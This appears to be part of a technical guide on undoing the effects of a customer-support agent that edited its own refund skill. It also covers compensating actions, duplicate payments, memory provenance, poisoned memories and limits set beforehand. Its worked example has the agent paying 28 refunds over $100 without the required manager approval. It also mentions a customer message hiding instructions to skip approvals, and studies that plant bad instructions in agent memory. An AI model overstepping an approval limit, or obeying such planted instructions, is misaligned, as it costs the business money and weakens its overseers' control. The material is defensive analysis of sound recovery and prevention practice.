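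Putting the reason next to the rule may also help. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how skills drift through individually reasonable edits. An agent that can't see the evidence behind a rule tends to move the rule towards the latest case. To counter this, the system links rules to the cases that support them. For the refund skill, one more sentence might be enough: "The policy owner sets this limit, and approval of one refund does not change it."

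The company can test whether this works by running the agent's background review 20 times on a copy of the original conversation. If any run drafts the refund edit again, the agent is still learning the wrong lesson, even if it now handles every $150 request correctly. The limit on the payment tool should stay in place whatever the result, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Once the reviews no longer produce the refund edit, the company can let the agent draft edits again, with a person approving each change to the refund skill.

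## What a rollback cannot undo

On 1 December the support company restores the third step of its refund skill, and new sessions again read "Ask a manager before refunding more than $100." By then the agent has paid 28 large refunds, worth $4,200 in total, without asking. It has also saved the note "Managers approve refunds over $100" in its memory. Nobody restored the memory, because the bad edit was in a skill. If the company now lifts its temporary block on large payments, the next customer who wants $150 back reaches an agent that has read both the restored skill and the note. If the agent follows the note half the time, it goes back to paying large refunds without approval, at a rate of two a day.

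Five kinds of effects can outlast the restoration of a file:

| What survives | In the refund case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the world | 28 payments, and the messages customers have read | Compensating actions |
| Running sessions | Conversations that loaded the faulty step | End them and start new ones |
| Copies | The faulty skill at other branches and in exports | Find and replace each copy |
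| Derived text | The memory note, and other skills edited to match | Trace it, then remove or rebuild it |
| Model weights | A model later trained on the 28 conversations | Retrain, or return to an earlier model |

### Money and messages

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is undoing the change can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The text of the refund skill meets these conditions, but a payment doesn't, because the money is in the customer's account and the customer may have spent it.

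The company can only take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. The idea comes from *sagas*, a 1987 design for long database transactions. A program splits the work into steps and pairs each step with one that offsets it. If a later step fails, the program runs the offsetting steps in reverse order.

A manager should first review all 28 refunds. If managers would have refused one in ten, about three of these were wrong, and the company can ask those customers to return the money. Asking all 28 would be unfair to the other 25 or so. Messages are harder to offset, since a correction doesn't make the customer forget the first message.

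The company also has to know which payments to examine. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of actions to repair. If the payment log includes the refund skill's hash, the company can list every payment the agent made using a faulty version. Such links are probably rare, since the survey found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any rollback mechanism.

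An undo screen should also show the effects it can't automatically reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback window that marks them. In the refund case, the window would show one restored file and 28 payments that still need attention.

### How well agents clean up after themselves

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs an agent's tool calls and pairs tools with their opposites, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. If a task fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the system runs the opposites in reverse order. In one test, an agent booked flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system cancelled them in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent never did, even when instructed to clean up. With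 GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but nothing in these results suggests that a stronger model solves the problem by itself.

The system also assumes that any tool without a known reverse action has no side effects, so during a rollback it would skip a payment it couldn't reverse. Waghmare and Sufi's default is safer because it puts any unrecognised action in the most irreversible class.

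An agent's attempt to clean up after a failure can do more damage. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs, mostly of shopping tasks, in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries did further harm, such as placing an order twice or emptying a cart the user had filled earlier. The agents repaired none of the 30 harmful recoveries behind that estimate. Most of the runs came from models much weaker than today's best.

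Duplicates are a particular danger when the agent doesn't know whether its action worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting the connection after a server had acted but before the agent received confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. On tasks they could complete, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. An *idempotency key*, an ID that lets a server recognise a repeated request, prevented every duplicate on the three tasks whose servers checked it, but made no difference where servers ignored it.

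Restoring a session can cause the same problem, because the agent loses its record of what it has done. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a point just before a payment. It paid again in all ten trials, each time with a new reference number, so the simulated bank processed it as a new payment. In ten trials without the restoration, it never paid twice. The refund program should therefore build the key from the order number instead of letting the agent invent one. An order with two legitimate refunds will then need two keys.

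### Open sessions and scattered copies

After a rollback, open sessions still have the faulty step in their context, and if the agent opens the corrected file, the context will contain both versions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. Ending the session is usually simpler than cutting back its context. With Anthropic's hosted agents, it may be the only way to remove a bad memory store, since operators can't detach one from a running session. Before restarting a conversation about a refund, the company should check the payment system in case the old session has already paid it.

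If two other branches installed the faulty skill on 27 November, reverting it at the first branch leaves their copies in place, and those need to be recalled too. Searching for the skill's hash misses any copy that has since been edited, so the company should also search for the faulty sentence, including in backups.

Anthropic lets a company archive a memory store that many agents share, which makes the store read-only and prevents new sessions from attaching it. Archiving is permanent, so the company should first copy the good notes to a new store. If the company has sent an export to another firm, it can only ask that firm to delete the export.

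### Tracing what grew out of a bad edit

The memory note survived because nothing connected it to the skill. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *AfterDeleteBench*, using invented secrets. They gave an agent a secret, built a summary that repeated it, and deleted the original message. A single question then recovered the secret about two thirds of the time, but never from matched agents that hadn't received it. In another test, only the secret's parts and a public rule for joining them remained, yet three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that listed the deleted message as a source. A filter that stopped agents from saving the secret again did not remove the existing copies.

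Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a full repair procedure:

1. Withdraw everything derived from the bad item, so that no agent can use it during the repair.
2. Rebuild what the remaining evidence supports.
3. Test each rebuilt item, and return to use only those that pass.

In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available after a deletion, correction or tool change. With complete provenance records, the procedure cut this to zero. When 1% of the links between items were missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when 5% were missing, 61.8% did, because one missing link can hide everything derived through it. The procedure also failed to restore many useful items. After deletions, it returned only 22.4% of the potentially repairable items to use on one benchmark and 5.1% on another.

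How many notes an operator loses by removing messages depends on how much text the agent had in view when it wrote each note. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) counts everything in view as a source, because any of it could have influenced the note, and a note is erased if any of its sources is removed. If an operator removes a random share p of messages, a note written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)<sup>f</sup>. With 1% removed, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the paper's tests, removing 1% of messages erased 3.8% of notes written from four messages at a time and 73.0% of notes written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. Answers based on the four-message notes were also better.

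An operator could instead ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted bad instructions in the memories of OpenClaw and Hermes agents, then asked the agents to repair their memories. On average, they removed the bad instruction in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they removed it and kept all the good memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and each program's built-in memory, OpenClaw did both in 87.5% of cases and Hermes in 51.2%. In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the refund case, a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid only until 30 June, the agent saves the details without the date, and in July it pays the wrong account.

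The refund note would be hard for an automatic procedure to find. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036. The refund note came from the company's own agent, so both methods would probably miss it. A note may also combine the false rule with something true, as in "Ms Lee wants the order number first and approves large refunds." None of the non-destructive procedures could remove a bad instruction from a note like that, so a person has to edit it.

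Searching for the rule's own words isn't enough either. In *MemCut* (2026), the facts that most often survived a clean-up depended on a chain of linked records, whose wording differed from the deletion request. A search for "manager" would miss "Kettle customers get their money the same day." Starting early also helps. *MemAudit* (2026), which looks for the memories that cause bad behaviour, works well while there are few of them but less well once they support one another.

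To finish the refund repair, the company deletes the false note and uses the provenance records to find anything else derived from the bad edit. It then tests 20 requests for $150 refunds on a copy of the agent with its live memory. A test with an empty memory would have passed on 1 December because it would not have included the false note.

### When the behaviour is in the weights

Suppose the company trains a smaller, cheaper model on its November conversations, which include 28 examples of an agent paying large refunds without asking. The new model may learn to do the same even if it never reads the faulty skill. The company could not fix that by restoring a sentence in a file.

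Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of damage on a small model trained to use tools. Repairing only the stored text kept agents from using outdated notes, but it raised the share of unwanted material the model suppressed only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adjusting only the weights raised that share to 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still relied on outdated information because the stored text hadn't changed. Doing both suppressed 86.4% of the material, and no later actions relied on outdated information. Retraining without the unwanted material suppressed the most, 91.8%, but took 8.4 times as much computing as the adjustment that needed the least.

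If the company has kept the model from before the training, it can go back to that model while it retrains. To know whether this is necessary, it needs a list of the sessions in the training data.

### Rollback and redaction

A rollback restores old content but leaves the bad version in the history, while redaction removes content from the history. The company should roll back the refund line but keep the faulty version, because it shows an accountant why 28 payments were made. If a customer asks the company to erase a home address, it should redact the address from the history.

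A rollback can undo an erasure. If the company erases the address on 28 November and then restores its memory files from 23 November, the address is back in use. The company should keep a list of erasure requests outside its backups, identified by customer number rather than by the erased data, and repeat the erasures after every restoration.

Privacy and auditing conflict because privacy often requires deleting the same text that auditing requires keeping. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if a message and everything the model derived from it are gone. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every revision for auditing and hides outdated ones from ordinary searches, so an address hidden this way would still be stored.

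Ordinary deletion may not erase much either. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory program, wrote the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. In their main test, someone with all the stored files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of 71 deleted secrets. Giving each memory its own key and destroying the keys of deleted messages still left 67 recoverable, because notes derived from those messages had their own keys. In the researchers' design, a note's key depends on the keys of all its sources, so destroying a message's key makes both the message and every note derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. With this design, none of the 71 secrets could be recovered. Destroying the key doesn't erase copies that had already left the system, or the same fact in another message.

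Thorough erasure can also remove the evidence of what caused a bad edit, such as a customer's message with hidden instructions. Before erasing the message, someone should add a short finding to the edit's provenance record, for example "a customer's message contained hidden instructions to skip approvals."

### What a rollback can destroy

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that someone else had changed afterwards. Restoring the whole earlier file brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Restoring it only if nobody else had changed the file protected that work but left the agent's edit in place. A merge like Git's kept changes to separate paragraphs and stopped when the changes overlapped. They saw the same loss in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before but also deleted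 a row someone had since added.

If the support company restored its whole skills folder from 23 November, it would lose a week of good lessons in the same way. Restoring the entire disk would be worse because it would also erase the logs of the 28 refunds, including the customers' names and the session that led to the edit. Hermes leaves its change ledger and archived skills out of its snapshots because, as Nous Research explains, an older copy would be missing some of the entries and skills.

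A rollback should also not restore permissions the agent has already used, such as a manager's one-time approval, because the agent may try to use them again. Zheng and colleagues found that a server accepted reused approvals when it checked only that they were genuine, and rejected them when it kept its own list of used ones. The company should therefore record used approvals in the payment system, where restoring the agent can't change the record.

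### What to limit beforehand

When the effects of an action can't be repaired well, a company has to limit the action beforehand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions a company can compensate for and requiring explicit permission for the rest. But asking a person about every action that is hard to undo would take too much time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs under a policy of this kind, which would have required 1,904 approvals. At that rate, the support agent's 40 daily refund runs, only four of which involve large refunds, would produce 63 approval requests a day, enough for managers to stop reading them.

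Another option is to hold an action until someone has checked it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a trial copy and queues outgoing actions until the whole task passes its checks. In 45 workflows designed to break a policy, the system stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Once an action leaves the queue, the system can only record it or help compensate for it. The system would also have let the 28 refunds through unless its checks included the $100 limit.

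A delay helps only if someone checks for problems before it ends. If the company holds each large refund for 24 hours but notices the fault after seven days, it can cancel only the last four payments, because it has already sent the other 24. If a program produces a list every evening of refunds without a manager's name, and someone cancels them before the 24 hours are up, none of the 28 goes out.

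The same reasoning gives the company limits for the other effects:

- **Payments:** the payment tool keeps its $100 limit and also caps the day's total, in case the agent splits a refund.
- **Messages:** the agent can write only to the customer in the conversation, and a person approves anything it sends to a group.
- **Deletions:** the agent moves records to a holding folder, and a separate program empties it after 30 days, or sooner when a customer asks for erasure.
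- **Copies:** branches read shared skills from one place instead of installing their own.
- **Training:** the company waits 30 days before training on a session, and leaves out any session that used a skill it has since reverted.

Under the training rule, the 28 conversations would not yet have entered the training data when the bookkeeper found the first bad refund, seven days after the edit. If a fault went unnoticed for six weeks, conversations affected by it would already be in the training data, so the company should base the waiting period on how long its past faults took to find.
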